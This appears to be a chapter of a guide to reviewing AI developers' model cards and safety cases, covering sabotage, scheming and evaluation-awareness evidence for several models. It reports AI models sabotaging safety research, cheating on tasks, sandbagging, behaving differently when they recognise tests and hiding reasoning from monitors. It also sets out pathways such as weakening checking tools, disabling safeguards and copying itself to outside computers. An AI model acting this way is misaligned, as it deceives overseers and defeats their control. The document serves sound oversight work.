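Readers can draw the wrong conclusion even from a complete model card. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's card for those models, which preceded the 5.1 versions, with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reports that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results because those results depended on Anthropic's internal software or on settings that customers can't use. It also reports that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

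The UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to sabotage safety research. Simula's most serious complaint was that Anthropic put this finding beneath a reassuring headline. Simula found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more about contamination than its competitors did. Because Anthropic included the sabotage finding, readers who go past the headlines can still learn about it, which they couldn't do from the model card if Anthropic had left it out.

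OpenAI made a bolder claim about GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It called Astra its most aligned model and told users they could delegate tasks to it with greater confidence. It supported this partly with a test it had built after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The test checks whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0%.

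That is a large improvement on one test. How far it extends to other tasks depends partly on whether Astra had trained on similar tests, since a model can learn to behave well on a familiar kind of test without becoming more trustworthy elsewhere. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to clarify how the test related to Astra's training, and conceded in the change log that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This answers the criticism well, but far fewer people read a change log than an announcement.

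In another case OpenAI dealt with the objection itself. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination and built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than the older model. OpenAI also disclosed that the results came from a special access programme, not the product most customers get.

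Developers also make simple mistakes in their model cards. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Mythos 5 because the summary gave the risk from misalignment as "low" while the body gave it as "very low". This time the summary gave the higher risk. Anthropic also withdrew a description of a grading change that it had not yet made when it ran the test. Anyone relying on a card should note its date and check the change log again before making a decision.

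### A worked example: Mythos 5.2 and biological weapons

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and judged that neither had crossed its higher biology threshold, CB-2. As the company defines them, a model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

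Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 on one of two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths, and submitted reports for grading. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, whose card Anthropic had published seven weeks earlier. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos.

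Anthropic was right to test a version without Fable's biology safeguards, which would have interfered with measuring what the underlying model could do. The tools are more of a problem. The teams reported significant operational difficulties, which Anthropic attributed to particular products and tool use, not necessarily to the model. The same model might have produced better reports with better software, so 3 out of 10 may not be its limit.

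Both human comparisons are guesses by graders and participants about what people could have done without the model. An overseer should ask for a measurement from a second group doing the same task without it.

It is also unclear what result would have counted as dangerous. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross CB-2, but asks what higher number would have shown that it had. The estimate of working days nearly doubled in seven weeks without changing the conclusion, and it is unclear whether a feasibility score of 5 out of 10 would have changed it.

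Anthropic seems to rely more on the kinds of mistakes its models make. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 refers to weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic had considered "disqualifying for CB-2". Mythos 5.2 still cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Judging models by such mistakes is defensible, because a model that can't tell a new idea from an old one is a poor substitute for a rare expert. But Anthropic alone decides when these weaknesses are no longer serious enough to disqualify a model, and Mowshowitz doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability ahead of time.

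An overseer should ask who ran the exercise, including who recruited the participants and who employed the graders, and whether the graders knew which model had produced each report. It can look for missing tests by comparing the new card with the Mythos 5.1 card, which had two automated tests relevant to CB-2. One involved designing RNA sequences and the other predicting whether altered virus shells would still package their contents. Both should appear in the new card, or Anthropic should explain why they don't. Comparisons with older verdicts need more care because Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons in August 2026.

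The public can check whether Anthropic's summary matches its results and whether the tests or definitions have changed since the last card. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but its safeguards block the dangerous biology, and Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations that Anthropic approves (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The public also cannot regrade the participants' reports, which Anthropic has good reason to withhold. Reviewers with access to Anthropic's private evidence can see more (see "Reviewing a safety case with the developer's private evidence").

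Secrecy can also make a test better. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's model predicts the outcomes of 21 experiments that seven academics had not yet made public. The model can't have memorised the answers, but outsiders can't check them. With only 21 experiments, a few lucky guesses could noticeably change the score. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, which seems about right.

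Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2 is plausible on the published evidence. An overseer who accepts it should record that they are relying on the company's judgement about the model's weaknesses, and that no published score would have required a different verdict.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is useful only if the model behaves in it roughly as it would in ordinary use. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and some then behave differently.

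Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal activity during an automated audit of its behaviour. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

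Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds no misbehaviour. By the rule used for the pharmacy assistant, the true rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. But if the model behaved well in 430 of them only because it had recognised the test, those transcripts are no evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. That leaves 570, and the limit rises to 3/570, or about 0.5%. If the model recognised the test 95% of the time, only 50 transcripts would count and the limit would be 6%. If it always recognised the test, none would count, and it could be dangerous despite a perfect record.

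Even this may be too generous, because it assumes that Anthropic's method catches every case. A model may also be more suspicious of the most tempting situations, which would leave only the easy ones in the remaining transcripts. But a model that believes nobody can get hurt may do things in a test that it would never do for real, which would make the audit too pessimistic. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude is allowed to notice a test but should act as if the consequences might be real. If the model always did that, its awareness would be harmless. But Anthropic counted only cases where awareness had affected a choice, so on a literal reading the model did not fully follow that guidance in the 43%.

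A model might deliberately do worse on tests of dangerous abilities, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and the new model did slightly worse on some biology tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, raises the possibility of sandbagging. SecureBio's results were also mixed, with some scores up and others down, which supports OpenAI's figures. But this doesn't rule out sandbagging, because a model that recognised OpenAI's tests might have recognised SecureBio's too.

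An overseer can ask the developer to report misbehaviour rates separately for transcripts where the model seemed to recognise the test and those where it did not. Anthropic already scores its transcripts for test awareness, so it has the data to do this. If the model misbehaves more when it seems unaware, the overseer should use that higher rate in its decision.

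## Attacking a published safety case from outside

After reading a developer's documents closely, an overseer can run an adversarial review, in which a team attacks the claims that look weak and tries to show that the developer's conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence. The fullest public example is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, in which Barrett and colleagues worked almost entirely from published documents. Another overseer could therefore follow the same procedure without special access.

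### DeepMind's argument

In May 2025, DeepMind published an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro, in use inside the company, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It argued that even a badly motivated Gemini would lack the skill to do serious damage. It did not try to show that the model had good aims, which would have been much harder.

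DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. It would have to match the most skilled humans at stealth, the ability to get around oversight, because ordinary oversight has historically stopped less skilled employees from sabotaging their companies. DeepMind thought the model would need only basic situational awareness, the ability to discover and use facts about its own circumstances.

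DeepMind then tested Gemini for both abilities. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which reuses the tests on a later model, describes some of them. In one stealth test, the model works as a customer support agent and can close more tickets by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. The model gets the best score by working out when it can break the rules without being caught. In one awareness test, the model has to write something longer than a setting allows, and it can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing the setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both sets of tests.

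The argument is valid, and it gives DeepMind some room for error because the model has to lack only one of the two abilities. That helps less if both sets of tests are wrong together, as they probably would be if the model deliberately underperformed. The argument also depends on the premise that severe harm requires both abilities. If there is a 20% chance that this premise is false, there is at least a 20% chance that the argument fails, however good the tests are.

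DeepMind released its tests for others to use and published a list of doubts about its own argument. Both made the review easier.

### Deciding what the claim covers

Barrett and colleagues first tried, and failed, to establish what decision the safety case was meant to support. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the case, but Google's safety framework, published later, described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. Each reviewer separately wrote down purposes DeepMind might have had, and the combined list had 14 entries, including justifying a release and heading off regulation. They decided to review the case as if a release depended on it, a stricter standard than a research paper normally has to meet.

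The reviewers also needed to know what DeepMind meant by "severe harm". DeepMind had elsewhere described it as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. Human extinction would count and a self-driving car crash would not, but many possible harms fall between the two. The reviewers therefore set their own threshold of a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They took the figures from a New York law on AI safety and from British government guidance on security risks.

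Another problem was that DeepMind worded its claim in two different ways. In the abstract, it called the model "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming, but in the diagram of the argument, it wrote that a misaligned model "could not cause severe harm" at all. After asking DeepMind, the reviewers understood that the broader wording was deliberate, because DeepMind expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The reviewers could therefore raise dangers that involve no scheming.

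DeepMind expected its safety case to hold for Gemini's immediate successors for four months, but gave no measurable condition that would end it sooner. During that time, its engineers would be trying to make the models better at planning and understanding their surroundings, because those abilities make a product more useful. An overseer should ask what test result would cancel a safety case before its expiry date, particularly if the developer is working to improve the abilities the model is supposed to lack.

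### Modelling the system and how it could cause harm

The reviewers next drew a model of the system employees would use, with eleven parts, including the people who assign and approve work, the software that assembles prompts, the memory, the tools, the safety monitors and the language model itself. They concluded that DeepMind had tested only the language model. This is slightly unfair, since the tests ran Gemini as an agent that could edit files and settings, but the tests did not include the memory, permissions and monitors of a real deployment.

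The missing parts matter because they could make up for abilities the model lacks. A model that can't work out where it is running may learn this from its prompt, or from notes in its memory from earlier sessions. It may also need little stealth if it can do damage through a series of small actions, none of which sets off an alarm.

The reviewers used this picture of the system to work out risk pathways, the step-by-step routes by which the model could cause severe harm. They recommend that an outside team do this before studying the developer's analysis, so that the analysis doesn't limit what the team looks for. The reviewers could not fully follow this advice because they had all read DeepMind's paper at the start of the project.

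The reviewers developed four pathways. In one, Gemini helps write the tools that check later models and makes a small change, such as a search pattern that skips certain files. Months later, a more capable model exploits the gap. In another, no model has bad intentions, but employees hand more and more work to the models until nobody understands the systems well enough to notice a fault. They also described a misaligned model that attacks directly, by disabling safeguards or copying itself to outside computers.

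In the fourth pathway, a safety researcher runs a test in a closed environment but accidentally gives the model a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The model collects passwords and establishes itself outside the company. The reviewers considered stealth and situational awareness helpful here but unnecessary, so the harm could occur even if DeepMind's tests were entirely accurate. They rated such mistakes moderately plausible. They based that rating on discussion rather than data, but the incident behind OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 also happened during a test.

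### Looking for defeaters

For the argument itself, the team used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in a 2021 manifesto. The author breaks the argument into small claims and must justify each step between them. Reviewers look for defeaters at each step, and the author must either answer each one or estimate the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable. The goal is what Bloomfield and Rushby call "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion.

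Two reviewers each examined half of DeepMind's argument claim by claim, then criticised each other's work. They published a list of 20 defeaters. Some were new, such as the point that a model with no situational awareness could still do harm if someone put the relevant facts in its prompt. But DeepMind had already identified ten of them, including that AI works faster than the people supervising it and that very few people had taken the tests for comparison.

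The reviewers object that DeepMind listed those ten and then concluded that its case would hold anyway, without estimating the risk or explaining why it was acceptable. Overseers can quickly check for the same problem. Many developers now publish a section on limitations, and for each limitation the overseer can ask what the developer did about it and how the conclusion would change if the worry were correct.

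The team also found that DeepMind sometimes cited evidence for a claim without explaining how the evidence supported it. For example, DeepMind claimed that its tests reflected the stealth needed for real scheming and cited the tests as evidence, but didn't explain why a model that can't fool a customer support checker also couldn't sabotage code. Feakins and colleagues found the same gap in a proposed safety case for cyberattacks, so it may be common in AI safety cases.

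New reviewers have few examples of defeaters to learn from. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a search of papers from 2004 to 2024, many of which contained parts of a safety case but no defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording each defeater. The reviewer notes which claim it affects, how serious it is, who raised it, how the developer responded and what risk remains. This would make it harder for a developer to acknowledge a problem without addressing it.

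### Searching for counterexamples

DeepMind's premise about stealth depended on the claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had offered little more than an analogy to support this claim, and the reviewers looked for counterexamples.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past the ordinary controls without anyone at the company needing exceptional stealth.

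Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so it isn't a counterexample by their definition. The CrowdStrike loss does qualify, and it refutes DeepMind's claim as worded. But it is weaker evidence about scheming, because it was accidental. Companies make enormous numbers of software changes, and an occasional disaster shows that controls sometimes fail, not that a clumsy saboteur could make them fail on purpose.

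The reviewers mention a more relevant case only in passing. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost billions of euros on unauthorised positions that a trader had concealed. The concealment was deliberate, and the loss was well above the threshold. But to use this case against DeepMind, the reviewers would have to show that the trader's skill at concealment was less than "top human-level", a term that DeepMind never defined precisely.

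### Weighing the test results

When a model fails a stealth test, the result supports DeepMind's safety case less if a stealthy model would often fail too, either because the test is too hard or because the model is sandbagging. Barrett and colleagues rated the support for each claim in words. They did not publish numbers for how often a stealthy model would fail, because the probabilities would have been very subjective and the tests overlapped.

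| Claim | Support from the stealth tests | Support from the awareness tests |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on them | Moderate | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability needed to cause harm in real use | Weak | Weak |

Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the useful evidence. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other it had to get forbidden content past an automated filter. The customer support test was less informative, because a model could fail it through bad planning. The reviewers thought a fourth test, in which the model tried to steer people into a bad decision, measured persuasion more than stealth.

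Nine of the eleven awareness tests required the model to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model could fail because it was unaware of its situation, because it was bad at using the tools, or because it noticed the setting and left it alone.

The two reviewers who did the weighing found that it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful". They recommend it only if there is time. A developer can do little to improve its case with a rating of "weak", but it would know what to fix if it were told that nine of its tests repeat the same task.

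### Building counter-cases

A counter-case is a reviewer's structured argument that a safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. It combines several doubts and has its own claims and evidence. For the pharmacy assistant, a reviewer could argue that misspelt drug names confuse both the assistant and the filter, show how often customers misspell them, and conclude that the developer has not established its one-in-a-million limit. The reviewer doesn't have to prove the assistant is dangerous.

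Barrett and colleagues raised three objections. The first is that DeepMind's tests could not establish that Gemini lacked the two abilities. They cite the narrowness of the awareness tests, the overlap among the stealth tests and DeepMind's failure to rule out sandbagging. They also argue that testing a model from the outside can never provide enough assurance for a system capable of severe harm. Safety engineers typically want such a system to have a failure rate of around one in a billion. Showing this at 95% confidence would take three billion trials without a failure, by the rule used for the pharmacy. No AI developer could meet that standard by testing alone, so the objection applies more to outside testing in general than to DeepMind's version of it. An overseer who accepts it has to ask for other kinds of evidence, such as examination of the model's internal workings or strict limits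 on what the model can access.

Another counter-case is that human oversight may be weaker than the safety case requires. DeepMind assumed that people would supervise Gemini at least as well as they supervise employees, but didn't specify who would review its work, how quickly they could step in or who could shut it down. A company may also be tempted to relax supervision to save time, and people tend to trust a system that has usually been right. In DeepMind's own test of whether models could steer people into bad decisions, current models succeeded without detection 35% to 56% of the time. This counter-case seems the most damaging of the three, because the stealth threshold depends on oversight working and these results suggest that it may not.

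The last counter-case is that tests of a model are not enough without evidence about the company that runs it. If engineers keep updating a model after the tests, the results may no longer apply. A model that writes the company's code might be able to tamper with the tests. Aviation and nuclear regulators expect this kind of evidence, but DeepMind's paper contained very little of it. The reviewers couldn't tell from outside whether Google lacked good controls or DeepMind just hadn't described them in a research paper.

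### Cost and timing

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months, or about four person-months in total. That was enough time for one round of criticism. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the work began and could comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing things that DeepMind could have supplied, such as the system model and a definition of severe harm. They write that, with closer contact, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before continuing. An overseer who can send a case back should usually do so when such material is missing. A developer could say what it means by "internal deployment" in much less time than six outsiders need to consider every possible meaning.

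A shorter review might have achieved a lot. Before the structured work began, each team member read the case alone and wrote down their doubts. Together, these notes already contained many of the problems the team later worked out in detail, and members with more experience of AI and safety engineering spotted more of them. An overseer with only a week could ask several experienced people to read the case separately and combine their notes. These readers would probably miss details such as the overlap among the awareness tests.

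The team also lost some good ideas during the longer process. When it returned to the first notes at the end, it found several doubts that nobody had pursued. One was that DeepMind had examined whether Gemini could scheme, but not whether it was inclined to.

The review came too late to affect the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind's four months ended in September 2025, and the review appeared on April 27, 2026, after Google had released Gemini 3 Pro. Developers now release models even faster. Anthropic, for example, published two major model cards seven weeks apart in autumn 2026. An outside team that needs three months would have to start before the release or focus on arguments the developer will reuse for later models.

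### What Google did next

DeepMind used this argument again in November 2025. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved three of the eleven situational awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges. Outside testers had found that the model showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts still concluded that severe harm was very unlikely, because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness.

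Whatever the original case was for, by then Google was relying on its reasoning to discount a warning about a model it was releasing. The reviewers' doubts about the tests apply here too. Google did say that it had not tied these tests to explicit criteria for accepting risk, because the research was at an early stage. Its report gives the number of stealth tests as five in one place and four in another. Google also ran the tests on a "similar earlier version" of the model it released.

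Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the review, resolves some of the reviewers' complaints. It defines internal deployment as release to Google employees, and singles out high-risk internal uses such as building security infrastructure. It also sets a level of stealth and awareness at which Google will assess the remaining risk and decide whether to accept it. DeepMind may have seen a draft of the review by then, but Google doesn't mention the review among its reasons for the changes, and there is no documented connection.

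Other complaints still stand. Google distinguishes "significant" from "severe" harm without quantifying either. It requires a full safety case only when a model reaches one of its higher, "critical" levels, and the new level for stealth and awareness is not one of them. A model could therefore become capable of evading basic oversight without Google having to write the kind of document the reviewers examined.

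Google has since looked more at how its models tend to behave. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model's alignment as well as its dangerous abilities, and sets out the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control. Behaviour can also be hard to interpret. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post on the Alignment Forum, found that Gemini 3.1 showed more scheming-related reasoning than earlier versions. A commenter asked whether the new model was less well aligned or just better at recognising an opportunity to scheme.

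### How reliably reviewers find flaws

It is hard to know how many flaws the six reviewers missed, or how many they would have reported in a sound safety case. They followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the system was unsafe. This helps counter the developer's confirmation bias, but people determined to find faults will find some in almost any long argument. Bloomfield co-created Assurance 2.0 and was also one of the authors who judged that it had worked well.

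An overseer could test reviewers as it would a safety test, by planting known faults in one safety case, leaving another as sound as possible, and giving both to several teams. The share of planted faults each team found would show how much that team misses, and its complaints about the sound case would show how often it raises false alarms.

*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) analyses how far human reviewers agreed when scoring 171 defeaters, or objections, that an AI system wrote for two industrial safety cases. One case covers a car's adaptive cruise control, and the other covers the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. The reviewers scored parts of each defeater as absent, generic, or specific and reasonable. Their scores can show whether they recognise a good objection, but not whether they would have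 thought of it themselves.

AI could reduce the work of reviewing a safety case. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) proposes using language models as reviewers because people find the task slow and laborious, especially when a case runs to hundreds of pages and they have to find the argument before they can assess it. But if a model produces a long list of objections, someone still has to separate the serious ones from the generic ones.

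Two people who review a case separately can roughly estimate how much they have both missed. Suppose one finds 12 defeaters, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's defeaters, which suggests that the second reviewer's 10 are about half of all the defeaters, for a total of about 20. Together the two have found 16, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers are likely to find the obvious flaws and miss the subtle ones. Barrett and colleagues could have made this estimate from their six separate first readings, but they published only the combined findings.

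## Reviewing a safety case with the developer's private evidence

Barrett and colleagues worked from outside DeepMind and had to guess at much that the company could have told them. A reviewer who has the developer's cooperation can ask questions and read private evidence. METR has published the longest series of such reviews, five between October 2025 and November 2026, all on Anthropic's reports about the risks from its own models. METR usually agreed with Anthropic about how dangerous the models were, but was less often satisfied that Anthropic had shown its assessment to be correct.

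### The pilot report

Anthropic began with a practice run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not quite negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding a backdoor in the company's code for a later model to use. It judged that each posed little risk, mainly because Opus 4 was unreliable at long tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex ones, and was unlikely to hold dangerous goals from one conversation to the next.

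METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared. METR read the complete report, including passages that Anthropic planned to remove before publication. It also saw sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not reached a threshold for autonomy. A small team at METR could ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel.

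METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of statements to confirm or deny. One was that nobody had seen the model perform badly on purpose at any point in training. Another was that METR had received all the information that researchers would consider essential for judging the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities. An overseer normally can't tell whether a developer is withholding something or has nothing to disclose, but a developer asked a specific question must disclose what it knows, refuse to answer or lie. METR asked that Anthropic's employees be allowed to read the answers, so that those who knew the facts could notice a false answer.

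One of the answers was wrong. Many models write out their reasoning before they respond, and developers check it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing suspicious things, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning and still act on them. Anthropic first told METR that its models had received a negligible amount of this kind of training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR attributed the mistake to miscommunication inside the company. An outsider could not have found the mistake, and Anthropic's own staff apparently didn't find it until METR asked for details.

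The correction strengthened METR's main objection. Bowman and colleagues had argued that Opus 4 could hardly be hiding bad motives, because it would have to work out how to hide them without writing anything down. METR replied that a model might not need a plan. Training could teach it to keep such motives out of its written reasoning as a kind of instinct, and to recognise a test without writing that it had. METR still thought this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

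METR also objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. For example, poisoning a later model's training data might be hard or easy depending on Anthropic's precautions, and the report didn't make clear what those would be.

Drafts went back and forth for nearly ten weeks. METR classes an issue as "significant" if it creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't change the report's main conclusion, and as "critical" if it would probably change that conclusion. An earlier draft of the review contained six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published review contains three significant issues and nine minor ones. METR agreed that the risk was very low.

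These exchanges improved the report for Anthropic's readers. But someone who reads only the final versions can't tell how much was wrong with the original, which is useful to know when the developer submits its next report. METR and Anthropic handled this better the following year.

### Two versions of a report on Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that Claude Opus 4.6 also posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR published two reviews of the report, one of the version it received on February 11 and one of the revision it received on March 3. METR recommends the first review because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it.

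METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers the February version and lists eight significant issues and 15 minor ones. METR's review of the March version lists six significant issues and nine minor ones. METR's verdict changed on only one of the four main claims in Anthropic's argument.

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the February version | METR on the March version |
|---|---|---|
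| Current training is unlikely to give a model dangerous, coherent goals of its own | Significant issues with the reasoning; mostly agrees | Reasoning sufficient; agrees |
| The alignment tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Reasoning sufficient; agrees | Unchanged |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Significant issues; uncertain | Unchanged |
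| Opus 4.6 can't reason secretly or plan well enough to do ambitious harm under Anthropic's safeguards | Significant issues; agrees | Unchanged |

Anthropic had assumed that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning. METR pointed out that earlier stages of training might produce them too, and dropped the objection after Anthropic revised the text. It also dropped a complaint that Anthropic had not specified which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

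Most of the remaining objections called for experiments. METR still wanted to know how often Opus 4.6 recognised Anthropic's tests and how this affected its behaviour, and it wanted direct measurements of how well the model could reason without writing its thoughts down. Anthropic submitted its revision six days after receiving METR's draft review, which was enough time to repair an argument but not to do much new research. An overseer who sees the number of objections fall should therefore check whether the developer has answered them with evidence or only with better wording.

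METR had some evidence of its own. When it measured how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR did not take the cheating as a strong sign of dangerous goals. It was more concerned that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed some low-level misbehaviour, because they might also have missed something worse.

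METR also asked Anthropic about more than two dozen points. Three of the answers led METR to drop an issue. For example, METR had suggested checking whether Opus 4.6 wrote out its reasoning when it decided to cheat on impossible tasks, and Anthropic replied that the model generally did. But Anthropic also disclosed problems with its experiments on whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than the report stated, which made METR slightly less worried about it. The problems also made METR slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had faults nobody had caught.

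Only one of the three reassuring answers led Anthropic to add information to its report that fully resolved the issue. METR knew why its other two objections had failed, but a reader of the report would not know.

METR found another omission by comparing the report with the pilot. In 2025 Anthropic said that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards and give the model more opportunities for sabotage. The new report left out this condition. METR asked Anthropic to restore it, and repeated the request in its review of the March version.

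METR read all five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report. Anthropic said it had removed four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR judged that publishing any of them would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much about the risk, although it thought some information from one passage could have been published with little downside. METR did not make a similar judgement about what Anthropic had told it privately and left out of the report. This is a gap in the method, because readers can't see such omissions the way they can see redactions.

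### A survey of 16 employees

The March reviews had already criticized Anthropic for relying on a survey of 16 employees to show what Opus 4.6 could not do. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined the survey more closely. That section of the February 2026 Risk Report covered the danger that a model could take over research and development, in AI or another field. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 or any weaker model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe this way.

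Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic therefore asked employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold.

Five of the 16 had initially answered differently, with three calling it likely and two thinking it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and wrote that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But in correspondence with METR, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short. It had counted that person as a no on the grounds that they were "clearly answering something different". METR proposed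 a more accurate summary, in which 15 participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

METR had missed this itself. In its March reviews, it wrote that all five people changed their answers, as the published account seemed to say. Even in May, METR had only Anthropic's summaries of the follow-up conversations. An overseer in this position should ask for every participant's original answer and any later correction. For 16 people, these would fit on one page.

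A single miscounted answer makes little difference to the result, but the survey's design was a bigger problem. The lowest estimate participants could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had believed the chance was 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. No set of answers to that question could therefore have shown that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

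Following up only with the people who gave worrying answers also skews the result. Suppose two people wrongly answered yes because they misread the question, and two others wrongly answered no for the same reason. The follow-up would correct only the mistaken yeses. Employees may also find it harder to give a worrying answer in a conversation with a colleague than on a form. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but still rated this a minor issue. It similarly complained that the wording might have nudged people towards the expected answer, because the key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

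Better wording might not have been enough. METR's earlier randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had left it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their own work. It was even more sceptical that they could judge the upper limit of the abilities of a model they had not used much.

METR also found a gap in the argument that a survey could not fill. Anthropic had considered only whether AI could fully automate research, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and wrote all the code while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed, without argument, that danger would show up first in AI research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted a comparison with fields such as cybersecurity.

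METR judged that Anthropic's original report did not adequately support its conclusion, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. METR still agreed, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field.

METR again published two reviews, but this time it wrote the second before Anthropic made any changes. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer and to add the word "modest", which the report had left out of its description of the software improvements. Those corrections would remove one significant issue and one minor one. The survey's other faults would remain, because Anthropic could not reword questions that people had already answered.

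### Whether it is true and whether the document shows it

A quick reader of METR's May review could easily miss how negative it was. METR calls an issue critical only if it threatens the report's conclusion, and METR had accepted that conclusion on other evidence. It therefore listed no critical issues, even though the report failed to support its own conclusion. METR acknowledged that it might have rated some of the issues as critical without the outside evidence.

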